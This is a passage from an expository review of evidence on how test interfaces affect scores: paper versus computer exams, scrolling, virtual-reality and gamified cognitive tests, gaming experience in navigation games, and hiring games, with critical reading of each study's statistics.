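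Horkay and colleagues don't assume the difference is an error. Word processors make revising easier, so pupils who are used to them may write better on a computer than by hand. Their typed essays would then fairly represent how they write at a keyboard, but not how they write with a pen. Testing everyone on paper wouldn't solve the problem, because it would disadvantage pupils who write best at a keyboard.

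The type of computer may also matter. Girls who used NAEP's laptops scored 0.39 SD lower than girls who used school computers, after adjusting for their paper scores, while boys showed no significant difference. Horkay and colleagues then ran a small experiment that randomly assigned pupils to laptops or desktops. Pupils scored higher on desktops for one of the two essays, but only 76 pupils had usable results, too few to show whether using a laptop lowered girls' scores more than boys'.

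### Scrolling through a reading passage

Math Online and Writing Online each compared paper with a whole computer system, so they can't show which feature of the system made a difference. Higgins, Russell and Hoffmann (2005), in *Examining the Effect of Computer-Based Passage Presentation on Reading Test Performance*, varied one feature, how the passages were presented. They randomly assigned 219 fourth-graders in Vermont, aged about 9 or 10, to read four passages on paper, on a laptop with a scroll bar, or on a laptop that showed one page at a time. The lines of text were the same length on paper and in the paged version. Pupils answered 19 multiple-choice questions.

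Pupils answered 58.1 percent of the questions correctly on paper, 56.9 percent with paging and 52.2 percent with scrolling. These differences were not statistically significant. The gap between paper and scrolling was 0.25 SD, but with only about 70 pupils in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a 2-point advantage for scrolling to a 14-point advantage for paper. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether scrolling lowers scores.

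Random assignment also left the small sample unevenly divided. Pupils in the paging group were better with a mouse and keyboard than the others. When Higgins and colleagues adjusted for this skill, the penalty for scrolling was 6.9 points and still not quite significant. When they adjusted instead for scores on a short test of computer knowledge, it was 8.6 points and significant. A result that depends on the choice of adjustment is weak evidence, especially as pupils took the tests of computer skill and knowledge after the reading test.

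Higgins and colleagues suggest that scrolling may be harder on pupils who know less about computers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level of computer knowledge.

| Computer knowledge | Paper | Paging | Scrolling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 74.4 | 65.3 | 63.0 |
| Medium | 62.0 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| Low | 45.6 | 48.4 | 35.1 |

Pupils who knew least scored 13 points lower with scrolling than with paging, while the other two groups did about equally well with both. Compared with paper, however, scrolling lowered scores just as much in the most knowledgeable group as in the least knowledgeable. Each score comes from around two dozen pupils, so patterns like these can easily appear by chance.

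Studies of older readers provide better evidence against scrolling. In two experiments that Sweiry reviews, Sanchez and Wiley gave university students texts of more than 2,500 words. Students who paged through the text wrote better summaries than those who scrolled, and scrolling hurt students with less working memory the most. Each sentence has a fixed place on a page but moves during scrolling, so paging may help readers remember where they saw something.

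Readers seem to understand slightly less on screen than on paper, even when researchers pool the results of many kinds of study. Sweiry cites three such meta-analyses, which found comprehension 0.21 to 0.25 SD lower on screen. In one of these, by Delgado and colleagues, the gap was somewhat larger for texts that readers had to scroll through, but not significantly so. Texts that need scrolling also tend to be long, so the effects of scrolling and length are hard to separate in the pooled studies.

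### Massachusetts changes its state tests

These trials had low stakes for pupils. NAEP doesn't report individual scores, and a pupil whose score has no consequences may give up sooner when the controls are annoying. Sweiry mentions a 2025 review by Dodds and colleagues in which only 10 of 78 studies drew on live tests whose results counted.

Massachusetts provided a much larger comparison with a live state test. In 2015 and 2016, its districts could keep the old state test, the MCAS, or switch to a new one, PARCC, which they could give on paper or online. *Is the Pen Mightier than the Keyboard?* (Backes and Cowan, 2018) compares pupils who took PARCC on paper with those who took it online in those years. The stakes were lower than usual because the state had promised not to penalise schools for their PARCC results, according to *Scores Were Lower When Mass. Students Took PARCC Exams on Computers*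 (Herold, 2019).

Because districts chose the format, pupils who took the test online may already have differed from those who took it on paper. Backes and Cowan used earlier scores on the paper MCAS to adjust for this. One of their methods, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups' scores. Suppose pupils in online districts went from 0.10 SD above the state average to 0.10 SD below it, while pupils in paper districts went from 0.05 SD above to 0.10 SD above. The online group fell by 0.20 SD and the paper group rose by 0.05 SD, so the estimated penalty for testing online is 0.25 SD.

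This method removes any lasting difference between the districts, but it assumes that their scores would otherwise have moved in parallel. If the online districts had already been falling behind, the method would wrongly count that as an effect of the computers. According to the Fordham Institute's *How does phasing out paper-and-pencil tests affect student performance?*, Backes and Cowan checked for earlier trends and found that they did not explain the results. A regression that adjusted for earlier scores gave similar results.

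In the first year, pupils scored about 0.10 SD lower online in mathematics and 0.25 SD lower in English. The mathematics difference is close to the 0.14 SD in Math Online, even though the two studies are 14 years apart and used different tests and methods. The Fordham Institute converts these differences to 5.4 months of learning in mathematics and 11 months in English, in a school year of nine months. The figures are large because, on this conversion, pupils' scores rise by only about 0.2 SD in a typical school year. These months describe the difference in test scores and don't mean that pupils had lost a year of English.

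It is less clear which pupils lost most. In their 2018 paper, Backes and Cowan found little systematic difference between demographic groups, but larger penalties in English for the lowest-scoring pupils. Herold's report on the version published in 2019 also lists special education pupils and English language learners as having larger penalties in English.

For pupils taking the online test a second time, the penalty was about a third as large in mathematics (roughly 0.03 SD) and half as large in English (roughly 0.12 SD). Massachusetts then introduced a new version of the MCAS. The paper and online versions of this test produced only small differences, according to *The Distributional Implications of Computer-based Testing on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences, the US agency that funded the research.

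### Why penalties fade

The second-year results show that a large part of the first-year penalty was temporary. The most likely reason is that pupils got used to the test, and the Fordham Institute says that Backes and Cowan's further analyses point that way. But by then teachers had also learned how to prepare a class for the online test, and schools had had time to sort out their computers and networks. The drop in the penalty can't by itself show how much each of these contributed.

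The small differences on the new MCAS are even harder to explain. Many pupils had taken PARCC online by then, but the questions and the software had also changed. A spokesman for New Meridian, which took over PARCC's questions, told Herold that mode effects appear only in the first year or two and that there was no significant effect by 2018. The claim agrees with the Massachusetts results, but it is based on internal analyses by New Meridian, which leases test questions to states.

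Other evidence suggests that penalties for testing on screen don't always disappear as computers become more common. *A Comparison of Paper-based and Computer-based Formats for Assessing Student Achievement* (Scrimgeour and Huang, 2022) matched pupils with similar characteristics and found small advantages for paper in all three subjects examined. In Delgado and colleagues' meta-analysis, the disadvantage of reading on screen grew between 2000 and 2017, although another meta-analysis found no difference between studies from before and after 2013. One possible explanation for a growing disadvantage is that people who skim messages on screens all day also skim when they need to read carefully. Practice with a particular test may teach pupils where the buttons are without changing how they read.

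The average penalty can also be near zero while the effects on individual students are large, as in Writing Online. Every year a new group of children takes its first state test without the practice that helped older children.

Fading also distorts measures of progress. Suppose a school gives its English test online two years running, and the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.12 SD. The school's scores would rise by 0.13 SD even if its pupils learned no more than usual. On the Fordham Institute's conversion, that rise would look like almost six extra months of learning. The same school would have seemed to get worse when it first moved online. Kappan, an education magazine, reports that New York State moved its fifth- and eighth-graders to computer tests in 2023–24. A simple comparison with the previous year's scores can't separate the effect of the computers from changes in the questions or the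 pupils.

### Equal prediction of later results

Backes and Cowan also asked whether paper or online scores better predicted pupils' later performance, including their high school grades. The Institute of Education Sciences reports no meaningful difference, which is reassuring for anyone who uses the scores to identify pupils who may need help.

An online test can predict later grades well and still put too many pupils below a pass mark, because taking the same number of points from every pupil leaves the correlation with grades unchanged. Good prediction also doesn't show that the online and paper versions measure the same thing. Jeff Wulfson, the state's deputy education commissioner, told Education Week (2018) that children now spend more time writing on computers than on paper. If schoolwork depends on computer skills, a test that partly measures those skills may predict grades better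 as a result, as can happen with reading skill.

Checking how well scores predict later grades is also a rather insensitive way to detect interface effects. If a paper test of mathematics has a reliability of 0.8, and mathematical ability correlates at 0.6 with later grades, the paper scores will correlate with grades at about 0.54. Suppose a computer version also depends on computer skill, with 0.3 times the weight of mathematical ability, and that computer skill is unrelated to both mathematical ability and later grades. The correlation with grades falls only to about 0.52, but a pupil whose computer skills are 1 SD below average loses about a quarter of an SD on the test. The average pupil lost as much in English in the first year of PARCC.

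## Experiments that change the controls or add game elements

When a school test moves from paper to computer, the screen, the answer format and the equipment all change together. Laboratory experiments can be more selective, giving people the same mental task with different controls or adding points, enemies or a story to it. Average scores usually change little unless the game makes the task itself harder, but few experimenters have checked whether the scores still rank people the same way.

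### The same tests on a PC and in virtual reality

Kourtesis, Lizarraga and MacPherson (2025), in *Immersive virtual reality assessments of working memory and psychomotor skills*, gave 66 adults aged 18 to 45 three standard tests on a PC and in a virtual reality (VR) headset. Half started with the PC and half with VR. In the digit span test, people hear a string of digits and enter it forwards or backwards. In the Corsi block test, they watch blocks change colour one after another and select them in the same or the reverse order. The third test measures reaction time, either to a single target (simple) or to whichever of four targets changes (choice). On the PC, people clicked a mouse or pressed keys. In VR, they held a controller and reached to touch virtual objects without pressing buttons.

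Participants also reported how often they used computers and played video games, and how good they were at each. Kourtesis and colleagues expected this experience to matter less in VR. The table shows how experience correlated with scores, with the signs for reaction time reversed so that a positive number always means more experienced people did better.

| Test | Gaming, PC | Gaming, VR | Computing, PC | Computing, VR |
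| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit span, forwards | .12 | .21 | .07 | .15 |
| Digit span, backwards | .13 | −.01 | .05 | .05 |
| Corsi blocks, forwards | .24 | .10 | .16 | .21 |
| Corsi blocks, backwards | .39 | .42 | .29 | .18 |
| Simple reaction time | .26 | .14 | .24 | .05 |
| Choice reaction time | .36 | .22 | .40 | .14 |

On the PC, gaming experience correlated significantly with all four Corsi and reaction-time scores. In VR, it correlated significantly only with the backward Corsi score, about as strongly as on the PC. Computing experience correlated significantly with three of the PC scores and none of the VR scores. Kourtesis and colleagues conclude that VR reduces the advantage of people who are used to computers.

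The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. One correlation can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance, and Kourtesis and colleagues did not test the differences. A standard test for comparing two correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the largest gap in the table, between .40 and .14. None of the other gaps is close to significant. With twelve pairs to compare, one p-value that low isn't surprising.

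Random error could also explain some of the pattern, because a noisier test correlates less with everything, including gaming. Simple reaction times on the PC and in VR correlated at only .36, so at least one version may be noisy, or the two may measure different things. Giving people each version twice would help show how noisy each one is.

The result for age is even harder to interpret. Age correlated significantly with only one score, backward digit span on the PC. Kourtesis and colleagues write that older participants did worse, but the correlation in their table is positive (.31), which would mean older participants did better. The correlation in VR was −.11. Age also helped predict choice reaction time on the PC, but only after adjusting for gaming and computing experience. Nobody in the sample was over 45, so the study can't show whether VR would be fairer to elderly patients.

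Switching to VR did change some averages. Digit span scores were about the same in both versions, but Corsi scores were about 0.3 SD lower in VR. Simple reactions took 0.48 seconds in VR and 0.27 seconds on a PC, at least partly because reaching for an object takes longer than pressing a key. Participants still rated VR as easier to use. A clinic that adopted the VR tests would need new norms, since an ordinary VR reaction time would look very slow by PC norms.

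### Adding points, enemies and stories

Levy, Solomon and colleagues (2016), in *Grouches, Extraverts, and Jellyfish*, turned a personality questionnaire into a game. The 212 participants, mostly aged 18 to 21, answered 60 questions in an online survey, then again by steering a fish. To choose an answer, a player touched one of five shells, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then swam into it to confirm. The website randomly assigned each player to one of three versions. The simplest had only the fish and the questions, and the second added bubbles to collect. The full game also awarded a point for each bubble and included jellyfish that briefly stunned the fish.

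The extra game elements hardly affected the answers. Average scores for the six personality traits differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale between versions. Internal consistency ranged from .67 to .84 in the full game and from .75 to .83 in the simplest version. Correlations with the survey used as the outside measure were .87 to .94 in the full game and .88 to .93 in the simplest version. Some of that agreement may come from memory, because players had answered the same questions shortly before.

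But the jellyfish and points did affect how people played. Players of the full game changed an answer 15.4 times on average before confirming it, compared with 6.6 times in the simplest version. The confirmation step probably let them correct accidental choices. If the software had counted the first shell they touched, the full game might have looked less accurate. Game elements are also less likely to distort scores on a personality questionnaire than on a skill test, because people don't need any skill to say whether they are perfectionists, and answering slowly didn't affect their scores.

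Game mechanics may matter more when designers score what players do instead of asking them questions. In Levy and colleagues' version with bubbles but no points, more conscientious people collected fewer bubbles (a correlation of −.24), perhaps because they were concentrating on the questions. In the full game, where bubbles earned points, there was no significant relationship. Levy and colleagues tested many correlations, so this one may be a fluke. Still, adding a reward could plausibly change what an action indicates about the player.

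Scores on tests of attention and self-control usually depend on speed and accuracy, which a game can easily affect. *The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance* (Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) compared three versions of a go/no-go task, which measures how well people can hold back a response. In the plain version, participants pressed the space bar for green objects and did nothing for red ones. The second version added points for fast responses. In the third, participants played a sheriff who had to shoot cowboys and spare civilians. Lumsden and colleagues randomly assigned people to one version each and analysed results from 287 of them.

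Points made no detectable difference to speed or to how often people held back correctly. In the cowboy version, people were about 2.5 SD slower than in the plain version, and their accuracy at holding back was about 3.3 SD lower. These very large differences may not have been caused by the story itself. Red and green are very easy to tell apart, while the cartoon cowboys and civilians had similar colours and poses, so the score probably depended on how quickly people could recognise a character as well as on self-control.

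Lumsden and colleagues conclude that points "do not disrupt the validity of the data", but they acknowledge that their design couldn't validate the task as a measure of self-control. Each person took only one version, and there was no outside measure to compare it with. The experiment showed that the averages were similar, but this is weaker evidence for holding back, because most people in the plain and points versions held back almost perfectly, which left little room for a difference to appear.

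Guy Hawkins and colleagues reported a similar null result in 2013. They gave people standard and gamelike versions of a choice task and a change-detection task. People enjoyed the gamelike versions more, but their speed and accuracy were the same in both versions.

Points can change how people perform, however. In *The Making and Evaluation of Digital Games*, a review of 74 papers on games that measure attention, Wiley, Robinson and Mandryk (2021) describe an earlier experiment of their own. Players who earned points for fast, correct responses became faster but less accurate. In Lumsden and colleagues' game, players lost a growing bonus if they responded when they should have held back, which may have discouraged them from rushing.

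Researchers often add game elements hoping that people who are less bored will produce better data. A review that Lumsden also led, *Gamification of Cognitive Assessment and Cognitive Training*, found no evidence that game elements improve data from tests, and some signs that they make it worse. In *Effects of Gamification on Performance and Subjective Listening Effort*, people found a game version of a hearing test no more enjoyable than the ordinary one and more mentally demanding.

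### When the average stays the same

A game can add construct-irrelevant variance without changing the average score, because it can help some people and hinder others by the same amount. It can also change how widely scores spread or which abilities they depend on. In the VR study, average scores for backward digit span were almost identical in the two versions (14.85 and 14.83 out of 20), but the versions correlated at only .52. Many people's ranks must have changed between versions, although some ranks would also change if people took the same version twice.

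Two experiments in Friehs, Dechant and colleagues (2020), *Effective Gamification of the Stop-Signal Task*, illustrate the problem with spread. In the plain task, people press a key to show whether an arrow points left or right, but must hold back if they hear a beep. The software adjusts the timing of the beep until they fail to stop about half the time, and uses that timing to estimate how long they take to stop. In the game version, the player runs through an enchanted forest where a fairy points the way, and the beep means that the fairy is a witch in disguise.

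In the first experiment, 24 people took both versions, and their average stopping times were 360 milliseconds in the plain task and 358 in the game. In the second, with 15 people in each group, the averages were 344 and 348. Friehs and colleagues conclude that the two versions perform comparably. But the standard deviation of stopping times was almost 40 percent lower in the game both times, at 33 milliseconds versus 54 in the first experiment and 46 versus 76 in the second.

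Scores may have varied less in the game because players concentrated better, which would reduce random error. Or the game may have hidden real differences between people, as a long and fiddly task does in the conjunctive model. The SDs give some idea of which is more likely. If the game removed only random error, the real differences between people would have a variance of at most 33², compared with a total variance of 54² in the plain task. The plain task's reliability would then be no more than about .38, which is poor for a test that some researchers want to use in diagnosis. If its reliability was higher than that, the game must have reduced some of the real differences too. SDs from such small groups are imprecise, but the second experiment gives nearly the same limit.

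Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that the game also changed where people looked, which the averages missed. People doing the plain task spent about 750 seconds looking at the place where the arrow appeared. In the game, they looked at the fairy's position for only 175 seconds and at their own character for about 600. They must often have noticed the fairy out of the corner of their eye. Healthy young adults managed this without slowing down, but someone with poor peripheral vision might not.

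A game can also affect two groups differently. Wiley and colleagues cite a study in which Delisle and Braun made a test resemble a fast video game. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) improved more than people without it. That may be welcome in a classroom, but a test for diagnosing ADHD needs the two groups to score differently. Making such a test more engaging could easily weaken the correlation between its scores and the diagnosis.

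The order of levels can also matter. In 2015, Yoon Jeon Kim and Valerie Shute compared two versions of Physics Playground, in which players draw simple machines to guide a ball to a balloon. One version had a fairly fixed order of levels, and the other gave players more freedom to choose. The difference changed how people played and therefore how well the game's measures worked as evidence of what they knew about physics. Neither learning nor enjoyment differed significantly between the versions. Only players with more freedom improved significantly on a separate physics test, but, as with the correlations in the VR study, that doesn't establish a difference between the groups.

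The null results are most convincing when a designer adds something small, such as a score counter, without changing the questions or responses. The large losses in the cowboy game came from replacing the pictures people had to respond to. For changes between these extremes, most of the experiments are too small to support firm conclusions. In Friehs and colleagues' first experiment, the margin of error for the difference in stopping times was about ±20 milliseconds, or nearly 0.4 SD of the plain task. That is larger than the average loss in Math Online, so an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that would matter in a school test.

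In Wiley and colleagues' review, 33 papers described turning an existing test into a game, but only 14 of them compared the game with the original.

### Learning the controls

Most people in these experiments were young adults who were used to computers. People who can't manage the controls may drop out and leave no score. For *Effects of virtual reality-based cognitive training in older adults* (2019), Zając-Lamparska, Wiłkość-Dębczyńska and colleagues invited 75 healthy older adults and 75 with mild dementia to play a VR game that trains memory, attention and other mental skills. They got complete data from 72 of the healthy participants but only 27 of those with dementia.

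The researchers attribute most of the withdrawals to the controls. Players had to remember what several buttons on a gamepad did because the headset kept them from looking down to check. Even after a tutorial, they were often too busy with the buttons to concentrate on the tasks. How easy VR is to use therefore depends on the controls, since reaching out to touch a cube is very different from using a gamepad the player can't see.

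This was a pilot study of training in which nobody tried simpler controls, so it can't show how many more people would have stayed if the game had been easier to control. If a test used the same controls, the average score of those who finished would cover only the people with dementia who could still handle a gamepad, and would probably overstate the whole group's ability.

People without dementia also need time to learn the controls. Levy and colleagues' players took 12 to 16 seconds to answer the first question with the fish, but less than 6 seconds by the fourth. They had already answered the same questions in the survey, so the controls presumably caused most of the delay. If speed had counted towards the score, the first few questions would partly have measured how quickly people learned to steer.

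In her doctoral thesis, *Scoring games fairly*, Clare Walsh (2020) studied early attempts over a much longer period, using the records of 200 children who often played mathematics games on the website MangaHigh. Across 21 games, the average difficulty fell from 1.78 logits on the first attempt to 1.5 on the fifth, with most of the drop coming right after the first attempt. A fall of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 57 percent.

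One game, Beavers Build It, starts with adding numbers up to 10. It was the hardest game when Walsh used children's first five attempts, but the second easiest when she used their best scores. She suggests that it was probably the first game many children tried, so they were still learning how such games worked. But some of the records covered as much as seven years, during which the children also grew older and learned more mathematics. A best score also benefits from luck when a child has had hundreds of tries. Some games moved the other way, such as Pyramid Panic, which was one of the easier games on early attempts but the hardest by best scores.

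The opponent could also affect a score. When no other child was online, the racing game Jet Stream Riders supplied a computer opponent that always finished in 61 seconds, while children who scored typically took 79 to 97 seconds. Walsh points out that children in distant time zones were probably more likely to face the computer, and so to lose, whatever their skill at mathematics.

Walsh concludes that first attempts give unreliable data, with signs of guessing, and suggests treating them as a trial run. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that first attempts are harder. It comes from two fit statistics, which compare how erratic the scores are with what a statistical model predicts. A value of 1 means they match. The values were 1.06 and 0.55 for first attempts, and 1.16 and 1.03 for fifth attempts. Guessing would normally push these values above 1, whereas 0.55 means the scores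 were less erratic than the model predicts. Children may well guess when they first play a game, but these figures don't show it.

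## Gaming experience and test scores

People who often play video games tend to do better than others on tests that resemble video games. They may already know the controls, years of play may have trained the skill that the test measures, or people who are naturally good at such tasks may be more likely to take up gaming. Gamers' scores are misleading if they come from knowing the controls, but accurate if they reflect greater skill, whether trained or natural.

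All three explanations predict that people who play more will score higher, so asking test takers how much they play can't separate them. A tester needs a second measure of the same skill that doesn't use the interface. For a navigation test on a tablet, that could be finding one's way through real streets:

lead on the tablet = lead in navigation skill + advantage with the controls

lead in the street = lead in navigation skill

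If gamers lead by 0.5 SD on the tablet test and 0.2 SD on the street test, the tablet's controls account for about 0.3 SD, provided that the two tests measure the same skill equally reliably. The street test can't show the source of the remaining 0.2 SD. To find it, researchers need to know how skilled people were before they started playing, or randomly assign people to play for a few months.

### Navigation on a screen and in the street

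Richardson and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2011. Gaming experience predicted how accurately people pointed to places in virtual environments on a desktop computer, but it did not predict performance on three tasks in real environments. We would expect this if gamers mainly had an advantage with the controls. But as with the PC and virtual reality tests, finding a significant relationship in one setting and not in the other doesn't establish that the two relationships differ.

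Later research with the mobile game Sea Hero Quest seems to point to the opposite conclusion. Its developers hoped it would help to detect Alzheimer's disease, because getting lost is an early symptom. Players study a map, close it, and steer a boat to numbered buoys in the right order. For *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding*, Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) recruited 60 young adults in London and Paris to play five levels on a tablet. They also had the participants memorise a street map for up to a minute, then walk to a series of numbered doors while a phone recorded their route. Because of technical problems, only 49 people had usable data from the streets.

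People who took shorter routes in the game also tended to do so on foot. With outliers removed, the correlation was .46 in London and .57 in Paris. Scores on the training level, where players only have to steer toward a visible goal, correlated .06 with performance in the street, compared with .44 for the hardest level. So the game measures more than skill at steering the boat. But the controls could still affect scores, because even with a correlation of .57, the two measures share only about a third of their variance.

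Weekly hours of gaming did not significantly predict performance in the game or in the street, but with so few people, a modest effect could easily go undetected. The published test statistics correspond to correlations between gaming and better performance of about .13 in the game and about −.05 in the street, after adjusting for sex. Both have a margin of error of more than .25, so they neither confirm nor contradict what Richardson and colleagues found.

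The tasks also differed. Coutrot and colleagues point out that the 2011 study was closer to another part of Sea Hero Quest, in which players follow a winding river and then choose the direction of their starting point. In the version done on foot, people followed an experimenter round several corners and then pointed back to where they had started. Scores on the two versions were not significantly correlated in either city, possibly because the game offered only three directions to choose from, which is a crude measure.

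Men did better than women in both settings, by 0.89 SD in the game and 0.59 SD in the street. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide (0.35 to 1.42 and 0.02 to 1.15), and a noisier measure in the street would also produce a smaller effect size there, so the extra 0.30 SD in the game can't be confidently attributed to the controls. Gaming experience is an unlikely explanation in this sample, because men and women both reported playing for about three hours a week. It could still matter in groups where men play much more than women.

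### Older people in the same game

Older players show the clearest sign of an interface effect in Sea Hero Quest. *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults* (Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the London experiment with 20 people aged 54 to 74. The table shows the percentage of each group who finished a level before a help arrow appeared.

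| Level | Younger group | Older group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (training) | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 97 | 65 |
| 16 | 90 | 40 |
| 11 | 67 | 10 |
| 43 | 47 | 5 |

In the street, the older group reached an average of about 91 percent of the doors within the time limit over the six routes, and the younger group reached about 90 percent. A clinician who saw only the game results would have concluded that the older people were far worse at finding their way.

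The controls may not explain the whole difference. The arrow appeared after a set time on each level, from 70 to 200 seconds, so anyone who steered slowly or stopped to think could miss the deadline. The street routes were easy enough for most people to finish, which could hide a real decline. The older volunteers were also fit enough to walk for two hours and had passed a screening test for cognitive problems, so they probably navigated better than most people their age.

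Differences within the older group were harder to measure. Only level 11 significantly predicted how well they did in the street, with a correlation of .41. Goodroe and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03, but this seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, and testing four levels raised the chance of a false positive. Level 43 was too hard to be informative, since only one person finished it in time.

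### Adjusting for gaming

When researchers have no street test, they often adjust statistically for gaming experience. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, analysed 817 people in the United States who had played Sea Hero Quest. Those who spent more hours a week on video games took shorter routes. After adjusting for other factors, the correlation works out at roughly .13, about the same as in the much smaller European sample, though the effect was significant in only one of the two studies.

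Men in the American sample played for 10.2 hours a week on average and women for 4.7. The estimated difference between men and women was 0.19 in a model without gaming and 0.10 in a model that included it. Adjusting for gaming changed nothing in the European study, but men and women there played for the same number of hours, so the two results don't conflict.

Yavuz and colleagues doubt that gamers' advantage came from the controls, because gaming hours did not predict performance on the training level. But that level may be too easy to reveal differences in control skill, since almost anyone can steer towards a goal they can see. Clumsy steering may lower scores more when people are also trying to remember a map, much as computers lowered pupils' marks only on the harder circuit questions. The researchers had also adjusted every score for performance on the training level.

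In *Video game experience mediates sex differences in spatial and navigation abilities*, Ziv and Hegarty (2025) gave 259 people a wider range of tasks, including conventional psychometric measures and navigation in virtual reality. Men did better on both small-scale and large-scale spatial tasks. Gaming experience statistically mediated the difference on most tasks, meaning that the results were consistent with sex influencing gaming experience, which in turn influenced performance. Spatial anxiety and motion sickness generally did not explain the difference.

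Neither result shows how much of the difference was due to the interface. For example, men might outscore women by 10 points in a navigation game because the men in the sample have played more games. Of those 10 points, 3 might come from knowing the controls, 5 from navigation skill gained through gaming, and 2 from navigation skill unrelated to gaming. The true difference in navigation skill would then be 7 points. Adjusting for gaming experience would remove 8 points and leave a difference of 2. The adjusted difference would be 5 points too low, a larger error than the original, which was 3 points too high.

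An adjustment based on a poor measure of gaming experience can also remove too little, leaving some of the advantage with the controls in the adjusted scores. People may not remember how much they play, and current hours leave out games they played as children. Total hours treat all games alike, but *Past Gaming Experience and Cognition as Selective Predictors of Novel Game Learning* (Smith, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the value of past gaming depends on the kind of game.

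Testing the third explanation, that more able people choose to play, requires data from earlier in life. In *From controllers to cognition*, Vo, Pahlen and colleagues (2024) had IQ scores from about age 16 for people in a long-running American study. They analysed 1,241 of its members, aged 28 to 49, who had taken ordinary tests of memory, speed and spatial reasoning, such as arranging blocks to match a pattern. Gamers scored 0.17 to 0.25 SD higher. None of the tests was a game, so familiarity with game controls is unlikely to explain the difference.

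Those who became gamers had already averaged 112.8 on the IQ tests as teenagers, compared with 109.1 for the others. Adjusting for this reduced their lead by between 35 and 54 percent, though a lead in spatial reasoning remained. So selection seems to explain a substantial part of the difference. The adjustment could be too large, because many of these people had probably played games before they were 16, and gaming may have raised their IQ scores a little. It could also be too small, because a general IQ score may miss an early talent for spatial tasks that drew some of them to games.

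If gamers are only about 0.2 SD ahead on ordinary tests of a skill, a lead of 0.6 SD on a game that claims to measure the same skill should make a tester suspect that the controls are adding to the gap. However, Sobczyk, Dobrowolski and colleagues (2015) note in *Issues and advances in research methods on video games and cognitive abilities* that some comparisons of players with non-players show a cognitive advantage for players, while others fail to replicate it.

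### Games that test cognitive ability

Sea Hero Quest players only tap to steer. The smartphone game Potion is closer to a commercial action game, with enemies to shoot, grass to hide in and a camera to turn. *Novel 3-D action video game mechanics reveal differentiable cognitive constructs* (Ono, Sakurai and colleagues, 2022) reports on 158 people in Japan, aged 18 to 74, who played Potion and took a set of conventional cognitive tests. The younger group was men under 50 and women under 40, because performance dropped sharply at those ages. The table shows how overall performance in the game correlated with the cognitive tests.

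| Cognitive measure | Everyone (154) | Younger (100) | Older (54) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input precision | .45 | .11 | .11 |
| Visual discrimination | .44 | .14 | .26 |
| Recall accuracy | .49 | .30 | .18 |
| Recall confidence | .24 | .35 | .10 |
| Abstract reasoning | .55 | .28 | .22 |
| Sustained attention | .04 | .07 | .18 |

The correlations look respectable for the whole sample, but most are considerably smaller within each group. Younger people did better at the game and at most of the tests, so a mixed-age sample would produce a correlation even if game and test scores were only weakly related among people of the same age. If a company validated a game on people aged 18 to 74 and then used it to choose among 25-year-olds, the whole-sample correlation would probably overstate how well the game distinguishes between them.

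Ono and colleagues conclude that Potion reflects cognitive ability in younger players but not clearly in older ones, since none of the correlations in the older group was significant. The table supports this less well than it may seem, because a correlation has to reach about .27 to be significant with 54 people, and two of the six are higher in the older group than in the younger one. The game was also so hard for the older players that their scores fell within a low, narrow range, which would weaken any correlation. Still, nobody has yet shown that Potion reflects cognitive ability in older people.

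To measure familiarity with games, the researchers recorded how often players used both thumbs at once, one to move and the other to turn the camera. The game doesn't require this, but people used to such games do it out of habit. Two-thumbed play predicted performance better than how much people said they played, just as measured input speed predicted better than reported computer use in Math Online. Adjusting for it reduced the difference between men and women only from 0.71 to 0.61 on the game's performance scale, and barely changed the effect of age. So unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain most of either difference, unless two-thumbed play is a poor measure of it. In the older group, two-thumbed play was unrelated to performance.

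Scores on some games correlate much more closely with scores on conventional tests. Heinrich Peters and colleagues built reasoning tasks in Minecraft with software that gives researchers full control over the tasks and the game world, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Minecraft can be used in assessment*. Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues (2023) report in *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* that the results correlated .72 with established tests of reasoning and mental rotation. Quiroga and co-workers summarise research in which correlations between intelligence and performance in commercial video games range from .60 to .93.

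These figures estimate the correlation without measurement error. A correlation of .72 means that the conventional tests account for about half of the lasting differences between people's game scores. The rest could come from things like knowing how to move around in Minecraft or reasoning skills that the conventional tests leave out.

### Hiring games

Employers increasingly use short games to screen applicants. If those games reward experience with video games, applicants may be rejected for lacking a skill the job doesn't need. Leutner and colleagues, most of whom worked for the testing company HireVue, studied two of its games, one in which players do mental arithmetic and one in which they match rotated patterns. Scores correlated .50 with a conventional test of cognitive ability. When 102 people played again within four months, their two sets of scores correlated .68.

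In a separate sample of 3,107 job applicants, the differences between groups were small. With the pass mark set so that about two-thirds passed, 69 percent of men and 65 percent of women passed, and their scores differed by 0.12 SD. Among applicants aged 40 or over, 63 percent passed, compared with 67 percent of younger ones, but the older group had only 49 applicants.

The scoring method partly accounts for these small differences. A statistical model predicted each person's result on the conventional test from how they had played, including how many levels they reached and what proportion they won. The developers penalized the model for producing scores that differed by age, sex or ethnicity. That may have removed some effects of the interface, but it could equally have removed real differences in ability, and the group averages don't show which. The penalty also doesn't help a 22-year-old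 man who has never played video games, because it compares groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and his groups did well.

Landers, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Driven Game-Based Assessment of General Cognitive Ability*, compared a set of games with conventional tests in an academic sample of 633 people. The factor common to the games was almost identical to general intelligence as measured by the conventional tests, with a standardised coefficient of .97. A general gaming skill can therefore have contributed little to scores across all the games. But the coefficient describes only what the games share, so trouble with the controls of one game would lower an applicant's score without lowering the coefficient.

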